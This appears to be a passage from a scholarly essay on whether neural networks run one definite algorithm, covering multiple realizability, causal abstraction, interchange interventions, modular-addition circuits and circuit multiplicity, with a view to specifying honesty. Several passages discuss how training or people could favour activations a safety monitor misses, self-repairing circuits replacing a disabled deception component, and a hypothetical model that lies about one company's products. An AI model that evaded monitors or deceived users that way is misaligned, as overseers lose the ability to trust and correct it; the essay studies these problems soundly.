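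Godfrey-Smith's *Mind, Matter, and Metabolism* makes a related argument from cell biology. Inside a cell, water molecules hit each larger molecule trillions of times a second, and the cell works by nudging this random motion in useful directions. It processes information as part of keeping itself alive. Engineers, by contrast, build computers so that ordinary use changes them as little as possible. Godfrey-Smith concludes that a conventional computer could share only a brain's coarser functional properties. He expects that replacing a person's neurons with chips would also change the person's behaviour, for instance its timing and variability.

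These arguments are strongest for whole human minds, and Godfrey-Smith is mainly concerned with subjective experience. He accepts that a robot with the right coarse organisation really perceives and learns, and that artificial systems can genuinely remember and infer. Cao is agnostic or even optimistic about multiple realization for very specific capacities in restricted conditions. Planning a deception has more in common with memory and inference than with pain. Unless a system has to feel something to deceive, neither argument gives much reason to define deception by the deceiver's chemistry.

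### Putting the detail into the function

A functionalist can accept what Cao says about neurons and include it in the functional description. As William Lycan wrote, "'Neuron' can be as much a functional description as 'pain'". If nitric oxide matters because of what it does, the description can specify that role and leave open whether anything else could fill it. Godfrey-Smith says his view can be put as a kind of functionalism, and Cao remains a functionalist while doubting multiple realizability. Pelczar, in *A Liberal View of Consciousness and Cognition*, contrasts Cao with Block, who now holds that biology contributes something non-functional to consciousness. The functionalist's reply does not work against Block's view, because a finer functional description would still leave that contribution out.

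Chandaria and colleagues take a similar approach to consciousness. To behaviour and computation, they add three finer levels of functional description: a system's intrinsic causal structure, its organisation as an organism, and its relations with its environment. They treat theories that require a particular material as limiting what can realise these levels. Much of the dispute then becomes about which level of description is critical.

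A simple example shows how implementation details can matter. Suppose a unit multiplies any positive input by a weight *w* and then by another weight *a*. A network where both weights are 1 and a network where *w* is 10 and *a* is 0.1 both return any positive number unchanged. *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026) describes the general rule that, for a common type of unit, multiplying the incoming weights by a positive number and dividing the outgoing weights by the same number does not change the function.

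Suppose we now train each network for one step to return 2 when it receives 1. The error is half the squared difference between the output and 2, and training changes each weight by 0.01 times the rate at which increasing that weight would reduce the error. In the first network, both weights rise from 1 to 1.01, so the output rises to about 1.02. In the second, *w* hardly changes but *a* doubles to 0.2, so the output rises to about 2.00. The same training step barely changes the first network's output but brings the second's very close to the target, even though the two networks gave the same output for every input before training.

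Two networks can compute the same function with weights of different sizes, and the same small correction can then have a large effect on one and a small effect on the other. A specification that has to predict how a system will respond to further training may therefore have to mention the sizes of individual weights, which supports the implementation view. A functionalist can still treat this as a difference in causal role, similar to the changes with use that Cao wants to include in a neuron's role. Merely reordering the units would not create such a difference, because each unit would receive the same corrections in its new place.

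With enough added detail, though, the description would fit only one network, and calling it functional or implementational would make little practical difference. How much detail to include depends on the purpose. Someone who plans to keep training a model may need to know how quickly its weights would respond to training, while someone asking whether a finished model is honest may not.

### When activations change and behaviour does not

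Matt Farr and colleagues apply multiple realizability to AI safety in *Management of Substrate-Specific AI Capabilities* and a related forum sequence. They criticise what they call the causal-mechanistic paradigm, the belief that researchers can break an AI system into causal parts and use them to explain its behaviour precisely. In their view, such safety work assumes that the structure of AI systems will stay stable enough for present methods to remain relevant, and that this structure is a reliable basis for safety claims.

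Farr and colleagues point out that a network's activations can change considerably while its behaviour stays the same, and that networks can partly make up for the loss of a layer. They call this the multiple realizability of neural computations, and conclude that causal analysis of a network's internals has limits as a safety tool that better monitoring could not remove. They expect the problem to grow as systems become more capable. Researchers who study weights and activations usually take the network's design, software and hardware for granted, and Farr and colleagues worry that an advanced system could disrupt any of these.

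The evidence does not show whether the algorithm itself is multiply realised. Activations might differ because the network is running the same algorithm in another form, or because it is running a different algorithm that gives the same answers. Polger and Shapiro warn against inferring that systems share a psychological function because they behave the same way. Only a change of algorithm would count against specifying alignment properties at the algorithmic level, and even that might not count against a coarse specification.

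Variety at the lower level also does not exclude a stable description at a higher one. The molecules of a gas can move in indefinitely many ways without changing its temperature, because temperature depends only on their average kinetic energy. Nobody could measure the temperature by following a single molecule, but the gas would still have one. Mazviita Chirimuuta makes a similar point about the nervous system by comparing it to a tornado, which keeps its spiral shape while everything in it moves.

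Some systems may have no such description. *Is the mind a program?*, an essay about simulating brains, says a good description must be simple, leaving out most of the physical detail, and causally closed, meaning that a system's present state at that level is enough to predict its later states at that level. Suppose a model can represent "the listener will believe this" by several patterns of activation. If it chooses its message in the same way whichever pattern it uses, a description that ignores the difference may be closed. But if only some of the patterns lead it to lie, that description leaves out something that matters. To rule out a stable description, Farr and colleagues would need to show that differences of this second kind make every useful description fail. A change in activations with no change in behaviour is not evidence of that.

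Their practical worry is harder to dismiss. A monitor responds to particular activations, so it can fail even when a good higher-level description exists. The comparison with a gas is also too reassuring. Training that rewards a model for passing a monitor, or a person trying to get past one, could favour the activations that the monitor misses, whereas nothing selects molecular movements for producing false thermometer readings. A developer who relies on such a monitor needs some idea of all the activations that could play the relevant role, including those that never appear in ordinary use.

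## Does a network run one definite algorithm?

Specifying honesty by an algorithm only works if there is a fact about which algorithm a network runs. Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, later challenged this idea, as did John Searle. *Computation, Implementation, Cognition* (Shagrir, 2012) summarises their claim that almost every physical system implements every finite computation. If they were right, almost any network, or even a brick, would run both an honest algorithm and a deceptive one.

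### The rock and the note-taker

Chalmers (1996) sets out Putnam's argument in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* Putnam compares a rock between 12:00 and 12:07 with a machine that alternates between two states, A and B. The rock is never in exactly the same physical state twice, because radiation from its changing surroundings keeps altering it slightly. Its condition in the first minute can be called *s*<sub>1</sub>, in the second *s*<sub>2</sub>, and so on. If "A" means being in *s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>3</sub>, *s*<sub>5</sub> or *s*<sub>7</sub>, and "B" means being in *s*<sub>2</sub>, *s*<sub>4</sub> or *s*<sub>6</sub>, then over the seven minutes the rock goes through A, B, A, B, A, B, A, just as the machine does. Searle similarly held that, on some interpretation, his wall was running the word processor WordStar.

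Chalmers replied that running a program takes more than passing through the right sequence of states once. If the system were in a state that counts as A, however it got there, it would have to go on to B. The same must hold for every line of the machine table, including lines the system never uses. Putnam's labelling doesn't guarantee this for the rock.

Chalmers went on to show that this reply is not enough. His example has two machines. One records all its inputs and always outputs 0. The other tests whether each input is prime, then outputs 0 anyway. Every sequence of inputs leaves the recording device in a different state, so we can label each of its states with the state the prime-tester would have reached after the same inputs. If we also give the device a dial, to supply states that the prime-tester could be in but would not reach from its usual start, then every condition about what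 would happen in a given state holds too. The device therefore counts as testing for primes, although it only records its inputs. By the same reasoning, any two systems that behaved alike and kept such records would run each other's programs, and functionalism would be little different from behaviourism.

Chalmers tried to solve this by describing a program's states as having parts, like the squares on a Turing machine's tape. A system runs the program only if each part corresponds to a separate physical region, and the regions affect one another as the program's parts do. The only way he found to get around this requirement was to have every region record the previous contents of all the regions. A device with three regions would then triple in size at each step, reaching about 5 × 10<sup>47</sup> times its original size after a hundred steps. He thought some further condition should exclude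 this device too, but he did not settle on one.

He also suspected that requiring separate regions was too strict, because ordinary computers often move a variable around in memory. The problem is pressing for trained networks, which often spread several variables over the same units.

### Intervening on both levels

In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) make the idea of mirrored causes precise. They treat both the network and the algorithm as causal models, which are sets of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. An intervention overrides some of the rules, for instance by holding a variable at 1.

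Let *L* be the network and *H* the algorithm. A map *τ* turns states of the network into states of the algorithm, and a map *ω* turns interventions on the network into interventions on the algorithm. The maps fit if, for every intervention *i* that *ω* covers,

*τ*(Run(*L<sub>i</sub>*)) = Run(*H*<sub>*ω*(*i*)</sub>).

On the left, we intervene on the network, run it, and translate the result into the algorithm's terms. On the right, we translate the intervention into the algorithm's terms and run the algorithm. If the two results always agree, the algorithm correctly predicts what interventions on the network will do. This relation is called causal abstraction, and it requires much more than matching outputs.

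Geiger and colleagues illustrate it with a task whose input is two pairs of objects. The answer is "same" if both pairs match or if neither does. An obvious algorithm has three steps. It records in *B*<sub>1</sub> whether the first pair matches, in *B*<sub>2</sub> whether the second pair matches, and in *C* whether *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub> agree.

Their handmade network does the task for objects coded as 0 or 1. Every unit adds up its weighted inputs and replaces a negative total with 0. From the inputs *x*<sub>1</sub> to *x*<sub>4</sub>, the four units in the first hidden layer compute

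*h*<sub>1</sub> = *x*<sub>1</sub> − *x*<sub>2</sub>, *h*<sub>2</sub> = *x*<sub>2</sub> − *x*<sub>1</sub>, *h*<sub>3</sub> = *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub>, *h*<sub>4</sub> = *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub>.

The four units in the second hidden layer compute

*g*<sub>1</sub> = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub> − *h*<sub>3</sub> − *h*<sub>4</sub>, *g*<sub>2</sub> = *h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub> − *h*<sub>1</sub> − *h*<sub>2</sub>, *g*<sub>3</sub> = *h*<sub>1</sub> + *h*<sub>2</sub>, *g*<sub>4</sub> = *h*<sub>3</sub> + *h*<sub>4</sub>,

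and the output is *g*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub> − 0.99*g*<sub>3</sub> − 0.99*g*<sub>4</sub>. An output of 0 means "same", and anything above 0 means "different".

The map assigns *B*<sub>1</sub> the value "match" when *h*<sub>1</sub> and *h*<sub>2</sub> are equal, and *B*<sub>2</sub> the value "match" when *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> are equal. It does not use the second hidden layer. For the input (1, 0, 1, 1), the first hidden layer is (1, 0, 0, 0) and the second is (1, 0, 1, 0). The output is 1 − 0.99 = 0.01, or "different". This is correct because only the second pair matches.

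A donor input whose second pair is (1, 0) sets *h*<sub>3</sub> to 1 and *h*<sub>4</sub> to 0. We copy only those two values into the original run. The first hidden layer becomes (1, 0, 1, 0) and the second becomes (0, 0, 1, 1). The total is −1.98, so the output is 0, or "same". The input still ends in (1, 1), but the network now gives the output it would give if the second pair did not match. The algorithm also outputs "same" when we set *B*<sub>2</sub> to "no match". Replacing part of a network's state with the state that another input would have produced is called an interchange intervention.

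The match between network and algorithm can fail when we set internal values by hand. Suppose we set *h*<sub>3</sub> and *h*<sub>4</sub> both to 1. Because they are equal, the map assigns *B*<sub>2</sub> the value "match", and the algorithm's output for our original input should still be "different". But the second hidden layer becomes (0, 1, 1, 2), the total is −1.97, and the network's output is "same". No input could produce those values, because *x*<sub>3</sub> − *x*<sub>4</sub> and *x*<sub>4</sub> − *x*<sub>3</sub> cannot both be positive. Geiger and colleagues therefore restrict this kind of abstraction to internal states that some input can produce. Outside that range, a network may behave in ways that its algorithm does not describe.

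A system can also have several correct descriptions at different levels of detail. In *Causal Abstraction*, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023) build a causal model of bubble sort that includes every comparison. Ignoring the comparisons gives a model of the list after each pass, and merging the passes gives one that only maps unsorted lists to sorted ones. All three are true of the same system, and the last is also true of merge sort. This is harmless because whoever writes a specification can choose its level of detail, but descriptions that conflict at the same level are more troublesome.

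### Variables that share units

In the handmade network, each comparison has its own units. When researchers trained a network on the same task, they could not find separate units for *B*<sub>1</sub> and *B*<sub>2</sub>. Geiger and colleagues report that the algorithm fitted the trained network only after the researchers rotated the space of activations in a hidden layer.

For example, suppose a network stores two facts, *p* and *q*, in two units, one holding *p* + *q* and the other *p* − *q*. Neither unit alone holds *p*, but half the sum of their activations equals *p*. If *p* is 1 and *q* is 0, both units are at 1. To replace *p* with a donor's value of 0, an experimenter works out *p* and *q* from the units, changes *p*, and converts back. Both units are now at 0, but *q* is unchanged. The function that converts the activations into *p* and *q* is called a translation map, and it has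 to be reversible so that the experimenter can convert back.

Such a network violates Chalmers's requirement of separate regions, but it would be unreasonable to deny that it stores *p*. Some translation must therefore be allowed, but it is hard to say how much. Geiger and colleagues describe another circuit for the same-or-different task, in which one variable, *D*<sub>2</sub>, computes the final answer directly from all four inputs. Another, *D*<sub>1</sub>, records whether the first pair match, but nothing else uses it. No part of this circuit checks the second pair separately. But *D*<sub>1</sub> and *D*<sub>2</sub> agree exactly when the second pair match, so a translation map can define *B*<sub>2</sub> as whether they agree. Redescribed this way, the circuit is identical to the algorithm that checks both pairs.

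The oddity appears when we intervene on *B*<sub>1</sub>. To set it to "no match", we must fix *D*<sub>1</sub> and also rewire *D*<sub>2</sub> to answer from the second pair alone. Geiger and colleagues acknowledge the intuition that this circuit does not really run the algorithm, but they still count it as an implementation in a minimal sense. They think the intuition arises because the algorithm would explain the circuit badly.

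### Any network, any algorithm

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if any reversible translation map is allowed within each layer. They proved that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that meets five conditions:

1. the possible inputs can be put in a list, as all finite texts can;
2. different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer;
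3. in every layer, each possible output has some activations that would lead to it;
4. the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order;
5. the network performs the task correctly.

They think these conditions are reasonable but accept that the second and third can fail. The second condition makes each layer resemble Chalmers's note-taker, because the layer's activations identify the input. A map can therefore label those activations with whatever values the algorithm's variables would have for that input. After a swap, the map has to convert the altered labels back into activations. The third condition ensures that some activations will make the rest of the network give the answer the algorithm requires.

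Because of the fifth condition, the theorem matches a truthful network only to algorithms that give the same answers, but it matches the network to all of them, which is still a problem for an algorithmic definition of honesty. If one network ran the delivery program with a single record of the bridge, another ran the one with separate records for vans and customers, and both met the five conditions, unrestricted maps would let each network count as running both programs. The definition's requirement that a single operation can switch a belief on or off, which excluded lookup tables, would not help, because a sufficiently contrived map can turn a complicated change in a network into a change in one variable.

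Sutter and colleagues also tested whether such maps can be found in practice. They adjusted each map until swaps in the network had the effects that the algorithm predicted, then measured how often this held for new swaps, a score called interchange-intervention accuracy. On the same-or-different task, maps limited to rotations and reflections scored much worse in the third layer of a trained network than in earlier ones, which seemed to show where the network made its comparisons. More flexible, non-linear maps scored almost perfectly in every layer, so their scores no longer indicated a location. These maps even scored over 80% on networks with random weights.

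The researchers also tested language models, using Pythia, a family of openly available models. Each test sentence describes two people finding something and one giving it to the other, and the model has to supply the recipient's name. The researchers' algorithm for this task has one internal variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. Non-linear maps reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size tested, even though those models could not do the task at all.

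This goes further than the theorem, which assumes that the network can do the task. The most likely explanation is that the maps performed most of the computation themselves. In a further test, a map fitted on sentences with one set of names had low accuracy on sentences with different names.

The restricted, linear maps gave more sensible results. In the largest model, with 410 million weights, they came close to perfect accuracy only at the end of training, and their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance. Sutter and colleagues see the appeal of allowing only linear maps but cannot justify the restriction, and they note that even linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model itself.

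Considering only linear maps could also miss real variables. Geiger and colleagues describe small networks, trained to repeat sequences of symbols, that use the direction of an activation pattern to store a symbol's identity and the pattern's size to store the symbol's position in the sequence. They knew of no confirmed case in which a pretrained language model stored a causal variable non-linearly. But if a model stored its record of the truth non-linearly, a safety team that tried only linear maps might conclude that it had no such record.

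### Thousands of explanations for six units

Even without elaborate maps, a network may have many explanations. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to search systematically for possible explanations. One network computed "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. Simpler logic gates can be combined to compute this in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is true but not both. Another is to check whether the first is true without the second, or the second without the first.

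The network had two hidden layers of three units. The researchers looked for every circuit in it that computed the right answers on its own, and found 85. For each circuit, they then listed the ways of reading its units as logic gates that were consistent with its activations, and found an average of 535.8 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. They also started with two candidate algorithms and looked for groups of units that matched them under interchange interventions. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm.

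Larger networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of circuit readings rose from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of matches found by starting from algorithms rose from 8 to 3,700. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match. Both numbers fell as networks had to learn more logic gates at once, up to four, which offers some hope that networks with more to do have fewer rival explanations. Beyond four gates, the fall was no longer statistically significant. Méloux and colleagues also found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final layers of a network that distinguished handwritten 0s from 1s.

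These counts overstate the difficulty for anyone writing a specification, because Méloux and colleagues treat two explanations as incompatible even if they only put the same algorithm in different units. A definition of honesty need not specify where a network keeps its beliefs. But some of the explanations do involve different algorithms, and for those it matters how detailed the specification is. Both ways of computing "exclusive or" work out two intermediate results and then combine them. If a specification required only that, the network would meet it under either explanation, and nobody would have to decide between them.

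Likewise, if several algorithms fit a network equally well, it does not matter which one the network "really" runs when all of them are honest, but it matters a great deal when one uses a single record of the facts and another keeps a separate record for what it tells customers.

### What a good match should predict

Geiger and colleagues reply to the triviality results by appealing to the purpose of explanation. People usually want to know what a system will do with new inputs or after further training, not only why it gave a fixed set of answers at one moment. Suppose a child can do the same-or-different task with shapes and faces. If she actually compares each pair and then compares the results, she should also manage with arrows, provided she can tell up from down. A match that depends on a contrived map gives no reason to expect this.

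There is some evidence that good matches help with prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work by Jing Huang and others, who used linear maps to locate an algorithm's variables inside language models and then predicted how well the models would do on altered versions of a task. In one task, the model judges whether a price falls between two limits, and an altered version gives the price in Turkish lira.

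This requirement deals with the worst of the triviality problem, since a map that works only for the names used to fit it will fail. Simplicity also helps more here than it did against Armstrong and Mindermann's perverse accounts of an agent's goals, because perverse translation maps seem to be complicated and hard to find. Sutter and colleagues tried several algorithms on the same-or-different task, including one that begins by copying the first object. Even their non-linear maps scored only about 50% for that algorithm, which they attribute to the maps not being powerful enough.

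But the requirement does not guarantee a single answer. Bubble sort and merge sort produce the same sorted lists, so a network's outputs on new lists cannot favour either one. New lists can only test the maps, by showing whether a swap that should replace the sorted left half of a list still has that effect. If the maps for both algorithms pass, the tie remains. "Exclusive or" has only four combinations of inputs, so there is hardly anything new to test the maps on.

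Further training can distinguish between some algorithms that otherwise fit a network equally well, but relying on it weakens the algorithmic view. A description that predicts the effects of training may need details of implementation, as the two networks with differently sized weights showed. Geiger and colleagues accept that predicting these effects also requires knowing how the system learns.

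Errors also make it hard to say which algorithm a network runs. Suppose a network fits the algorithm that compares each pair, except that it treats two particular objects as matching when they do not. We could say that it runs this algorithm but misrepresents those objects, or that it perfectly runs a different algorithm with the exception built in. Geiger and colleagues think that the simpler algorithm may explain more even though it fits less exactly, particularly if the wider system tends to correct the answer.

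This choice could determine whether a model counts as honest. Suppose a model answers truthfully except when someone asks about one company's products. It might have an honest procedure and some false beliefs, or a procedure that makes an exception for that company. These descriptions lead to different predictions. If the model is mistaken, good evidence about the products should change what it tells people. If it makes an exception, it could use the evidence in other tasks and still give customers the same false answer.

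A network can therefore run a definite algorithm relative to a set of permitted maps, a level of detail, and a range of conditions under which the match must hold. Developers could specify all three before testing a model, so that nobody could defend a favoured description afterwards by inventing a map. Another team might reasonably choose differently and reach a different verdict. Chalmers observed that, for physical systems generally, an observer is free to choose which computational description to consider, but whether that description fits is objective.

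### Comparing networks without naming the algorithm

Sometimes it would be enough to know that two networks run the same algorithm, without knowing what that algorithm is. A team that had studied a small model thoroughly could then apply its findings to a large one. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, propose a criterion for this, under which two interpretations are equivalent if every network that implements one also implements the other.

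Nobody can list all those networks, so Sun and Toneva estimate the answer by sampling. They make variants of each network by altering parts that do not affect how it does the task. They then measure how well a linear map converts one network's activations into another's. If the two original networks share an interpretation, the second should be at least as close to the first as the first's variants are. The score runs from 0, when the two groups can always be told apart by their activations, to 1, when they never can.

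They tested this on networks that decide whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10. They wrote six algorithms for the task, four that sort the numbers first and two that look for duplicates by counting. For each algorithm they made 100 networks with different designs and weights, all at least 96% accurate. Pairs of networks with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of a sorting network and a counting network averaged 0.01. The method therefore detected broad similarity between algorithms as well as exact matches.

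Sun and Toneva also compared Pythia models with OpenAI's older GPT-2 models on the task of naming a gift's recipient. Earlier researchers had found that the two families use different circuits for it. Scores averaged 0.73 and 0.92 within the families and 0.13 between them. But two Pythia models resembled a GPT-2 model more than expected, and it is still unclear why.

The criterion still depends on which maps are allowed. No network with different weights can share an interpretation that keeps every detail of a network if only one map is permitted, whereas any network that computes the same function can share an interpretation that covers only inputs and outputs if every map is permitted. Sun and Toneva chose a linear measure of similarity partly because it is easy to compute, and they acknowledge that it may describe some activations poorly. Their method also requires some interpretation.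 To make variants of the language models, they had to know which parts the task did not use, so they relied on circuits that other researchers had already found.

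## How much do networks that behave alike differ inside?

Modular addition has become a standard test of whether separately trained networks learn the same method. It works like adding hours on a twelve-hour clock, where 8 + 6 = 2 because counting starts again after 12. The task is small enough for researchers to study a whole network, and they have described two methods that networks use for it. They still disagree about whether the two methods are really different.

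### Adding on a clock face

Both methods first place the numbers evenly around a circle. With twelve numbers, each step is 30°, so 8 is at 240° and 6 is at 180°.

The Clock method adds the angles. 240° + 180° = 420°, which is a full turn plus 60°, and 60° is the position of 2. A network stores each number as a pair of coordinates and not as an angle, so it has to add the angles by multiplying coordinates:

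cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*,

with a similar formula for the sine.

The Pizza method averages the two points. The midpoint between 8 and 6 lies at 210°, at 0.87 of the circle's radius from the centre. Every pair that adds up to 2 has its midpoint on the line through the centre from 30° to 210°. The midpoint of 0 and 2, for example, lies at 30°. Each of the twelve answers has its own line, so the network only has to find the line nearest to the midpoint. The regions around the lines look like slices of a pizza. This method uses only sums and absolute values, which simple units compute easily, and doesn't need to multiply one input by the other.

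Pizza fails when the two numbers are directly opposite each other. For example, 1 is at 30° and 7 is at 210°, so their midpoint is the centre, where all twelve lines cross. The midpoints of 2 and 8 and of 3 and 9 are also at the centre, so the midpoint can't distinguish the three sums, which are 8, 10 and 0. Clock still works for 1 and 7, because 30° + 210° = 240°, the position of 8. A network that uses Pizza can handle these pairs by using a second circle as well. If each step on that circle is 60°, then 1 and 7 land on the same point, 2 and 8 on another, and 3 and 9 on a third, so the three midpoints are different.

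In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add on a clock with 59 numbers. One design used standard attention, which allows the network to multiply, while the other held the attention weights constant, so that the attention mechanism could only add. Both networks learned the task perfectly.

The researchers identified each network's method by measuring how the score for an answer would change if they nudged the stored position of either input. Under Pizza only the average matters, so nudging either number has the same effect, whereas under Clock the effect of nudging one number depends on the other. The similarity between the two effects, called gradient symmetry, was 99.4% in the network with fixed attention and 33.4% in the ordinary one.

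They also measured "distance irrelevance", which is 0 if the gap between the inputs explains all the variation in the network's score for the right answer, and 1 if it explains none. Pizza should give the right answer a lower score when the inputs are far apart, because their midpoint is close to the centre. Distance irrelevance was 0.17 for the network with fixed attention and 0.85 for the ordinary one. This measure uses only outputs, so a user could tell the networks apart by seeing their scores, though not from their answers alone.

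The networks differed more clearly when the researchers deleted some of the circles. With one circle left, the Pizza network was right 32.8% of the time, and its errors clustered at particular differences between the inputs. The Clock network needed only three circles to be right every time, while the Pizza network with three was right 91.4% of the time.

Zhong and colleagues then gradually increased the strength of attention from one design to the other. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock, and wider networks switched at higher attention strengths. Some networks seemed to use Clock on some circles and Pizza on others. Only 34% of the one-layer networks arranged the numbers in circles. Others placed them along lines or twisted curves, and the researchers did not work out how those networks added.

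### One algorithm or two?

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, argue that Clock and Pizza are versions of one algorithm, which they call the approximate Chinese Remainder Theorem. Under the exact theorem, several small clocks can replace one large one. To add 8 and 6 on a twelve-hour clock, it is enough to track the remainders after division by 3 and by 4. These are 2 and 0 for 8, and 0 and 2 for 6, so adding them gives 2 and 2 for the answer. On the twelve-hour clock, 2, 5, 8 and 11 leave 2 after division by 3, and of these only 2 also leaves 2 after division by 4.

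Because 59 is prime, a clock with 59 numbers does not break up into smaller ones, but McCracken and colleagues found that networks use a looser version of the same idea. Each circle puts the numbers in a different order, and each unit responds to answers that lie along one arc of its circle. In Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network, for example, the neighbours of a number were 7 away from it on one circle, 20 away on another and 4 away on a third. If the right answer is 20, the first circle also gives high scores to 13 and 27, the second to 0 and 40, and the third to 16 and 24, but only 20 scores high on all three.

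In a simplified model of such a network, the score for a candidate *k* when the right answer is *c* is the sum of

cos(2π*f*(*k* − *c*)/59)

over the circles, where *f* is the number of places between 0 and 1 on the circle. The three circles have *f* = 17, 3 and 44. The right answer scores 1 on each, or 3 in total. The candidate 27 scores 0.99 on the first circle, but −0.62 and 0.19 on the others, for a total of 0.56.

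McCracken and colleagues proved that the number of circles a network needs for a comfortable margin grows only with the logarithm of the size of the clock. In the networks they trained, the number grew at about that rate. On a clock with 66 numbers, which breaks up into smaller clocks, networks more often learned circles that matched the exact theorem. Across many designs and training settings, the researchers could also replace the activity of individual units with simple waves without reducing accuracy, which is good evidence that the description fits.

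They compare their algorithm to breadth-first search, which explores a map by visiting all the nearest places before any that are further away. Programmers can store the list of places still to visit in different ways, and the program is still a breadth-first search. Similarly, Clock and Pizza would be two ways of carrying out one step of the same algorithm.

In December 2025, some of the same researchers went further. In *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues conclude that Clock is possible in theory but does not arise naturally in practice. They downloaded the network that Zhong and colleagues had presented as a Clock and plotted how one group of its units responded to every pair of inputs. The points filled a disc, as they would if the network averaged its inputs, whereas adding angles would have put them on the rim. Across 703 trained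 networks of each design, those with ordinary and fixed attention produced almost the same patterns.

Another design, which receives the two inputs side by side instead of adding them first, produced a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut. The torus here needs four coordinates and a disc only two, but adding the four in pairs gives the disc. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues therefore place all the networks in one family.

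Their own measurements are partly consistent with Zhong and colleagues' view. Gradient symmetry still clearly separated the two attention designs, though not in every case. Some units in the ordinary design also responded to the sum as Clock requires, so that design may do a little of what Clock describes. Turning the torus into a disc also discards information. The pairs (1, 7) and (2, 8) are separate points on a torus, but both fall at the centre of a disc. Different sums can therefore be hard for two networks in the same family.

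Whether these networks run the same algorithm depends on how detailed the description is. "Narrow down the answer on several circles and choose the candidate that does best overall" is true of all of them, just as "compare pairs of items" is true of both bubble sort and merge sort. A description that specifies averaging or multiplying distinguishes the networks, and is the one to use for predicting which sums a damaged network will get wrong. McCracken and colleagues had an old theorem as a guide to what the common plan might be. Nobody has an equivalent for honesty, so researchers who found two honest models with apparently different methods would have little guidance on where to look for a shared method.

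### Many circuits in one model

Language models are too large for this kind of complete analysis, so researchers usually look for a circuit, a small part of the model that is enough to do a task. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model has only one circuit for each task. They used OpenAI's GPT-2 and the task of naming a gift's recipient. Their program searched the roughly 32,500 connections between the model's components for a small set that could do the task with all the others cut. They then searched again with a penalty for reusing connections from the first set.

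The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections, and each named the right person every time. They shared 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections that either used. Two random selections of those sizes would share about 46. Pairs of circuits for other tasks overlapped by 5% to 11%. Méloux and colleagues had already found many circuits in networks of a few units, but these circuits came from a pretrained language model doing a task with words.

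The 4.1% is weaker evidence than it seems that each circuit uses a completely different mechanism. The twenty circuits Chen and colleagues found for the task had only 11 connections in common, but those 11 alone gave the right answer more than 90% of the time. A set of three connections was right 86.7% of the time. Cutting any one of the three from the full model made almost no difference, but cutting any two reduced its accuracy to about 31%. Chen and colleagues deny that these connections are an essential core, because they could find good circuits without any of them after dividing the sentences into two groups by the order of the names. The model seems to have a common route for the whole task and alternative routes for parts of it.

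The model may also not rely on a set of connections that can produce the behavior alone. Chen and colleagues explain their result partly by the number of possible sets, which is so large that some must produce nearly the same total. If that is right, some of the circuits may reflect the search more than the model. Some may also carry out the same steps through different parts, as in some of Méloux and colleagues' explanations.

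Researchers had earlier found evidence of spare routes by disabling parts of models. Chen and colleagues recount that the first study of the gift task, by Kevin Wang and others, found backup attention heads that did little until the researchers disabled the main ones. In 2023 McGrath and colleagues described the "hydra effect", in which another component takes over when researchers disable an important head or layer. Because of this self-repair, a component may have been active even if disabling it changed nothing. Similarly, if a team disabled the part of a model it thought produced deception, another part might take over the same job. Chen and colleagues think their circuits differ from backups because the circuits are active while the model runs normally.

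A model can also use several mechanisms for what people regard as a single task. Rai, Geva and Yao (2026), in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, varied the wording, difficulty or subject matter of four tasks and found a circuit for each version. They compared 136 pairs of versions across three models. In 43 pairs each circuit worked on the other version, in 86 only one did, and in 7 neither did. In one task, the model reads a list of objects and the boxes they are in, then has to say what a particular box contains. In one model, the circuit for the first object on the list recovered 93% of the full model's performance on that object but only 27% on the eighth. One-way transfer may mean only that one circuit includes the other, so the 7 pairs with no transfer are the clearest evidence of separate mechanisms.

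Rai and colleagues also searched for a single circuit using a mix of addition and box-task examples. The circuit they found scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on boxes, where 1 means matching the full model, even though the circuit for either task alone did badly on the other. A high score therefore does not show that there is only one mechanism. If researchers found a single circuit that accounted for many kinds of lie, it might combine several unrelated mechanisms.

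### What experiments can certify

*Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, November 2026) reports that networks that behave alike differed in how many units carried the answer. The researchers trained 30 small networks to read a string of 0s and 1s and track whether the number of 1s so far was odd. All 30 were perfectly accurate. The researchers then used interchange interventions to look for the smallest set of units in each network that carried the running answer. A set qualified if swapping in its values from a donor input produced that input's answer more than 90% of the time. Ten networks needed two units, nineteen needed three and one needed four.

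Language models differed in the same way. On the gift task, GPT-2 needed three attention heads, while five models of the same design that other researchers had trained needed two each. To recall a country's capital, a model with 1.5 billion weights needed two heads, but a smaller and a larger model from the same family each needed three. All three models were at least 99.9% accurate.

These counts depend on the cut-off. With a cut-off of 95% instead of 90%, one language model's count went from two heads to three and back during the second half of its training. A tiny change in how well the best pair works can move it above or below the cut-off, so a different count need not mean a very different mechanism. The counts also don't show what steps the heads carry out.

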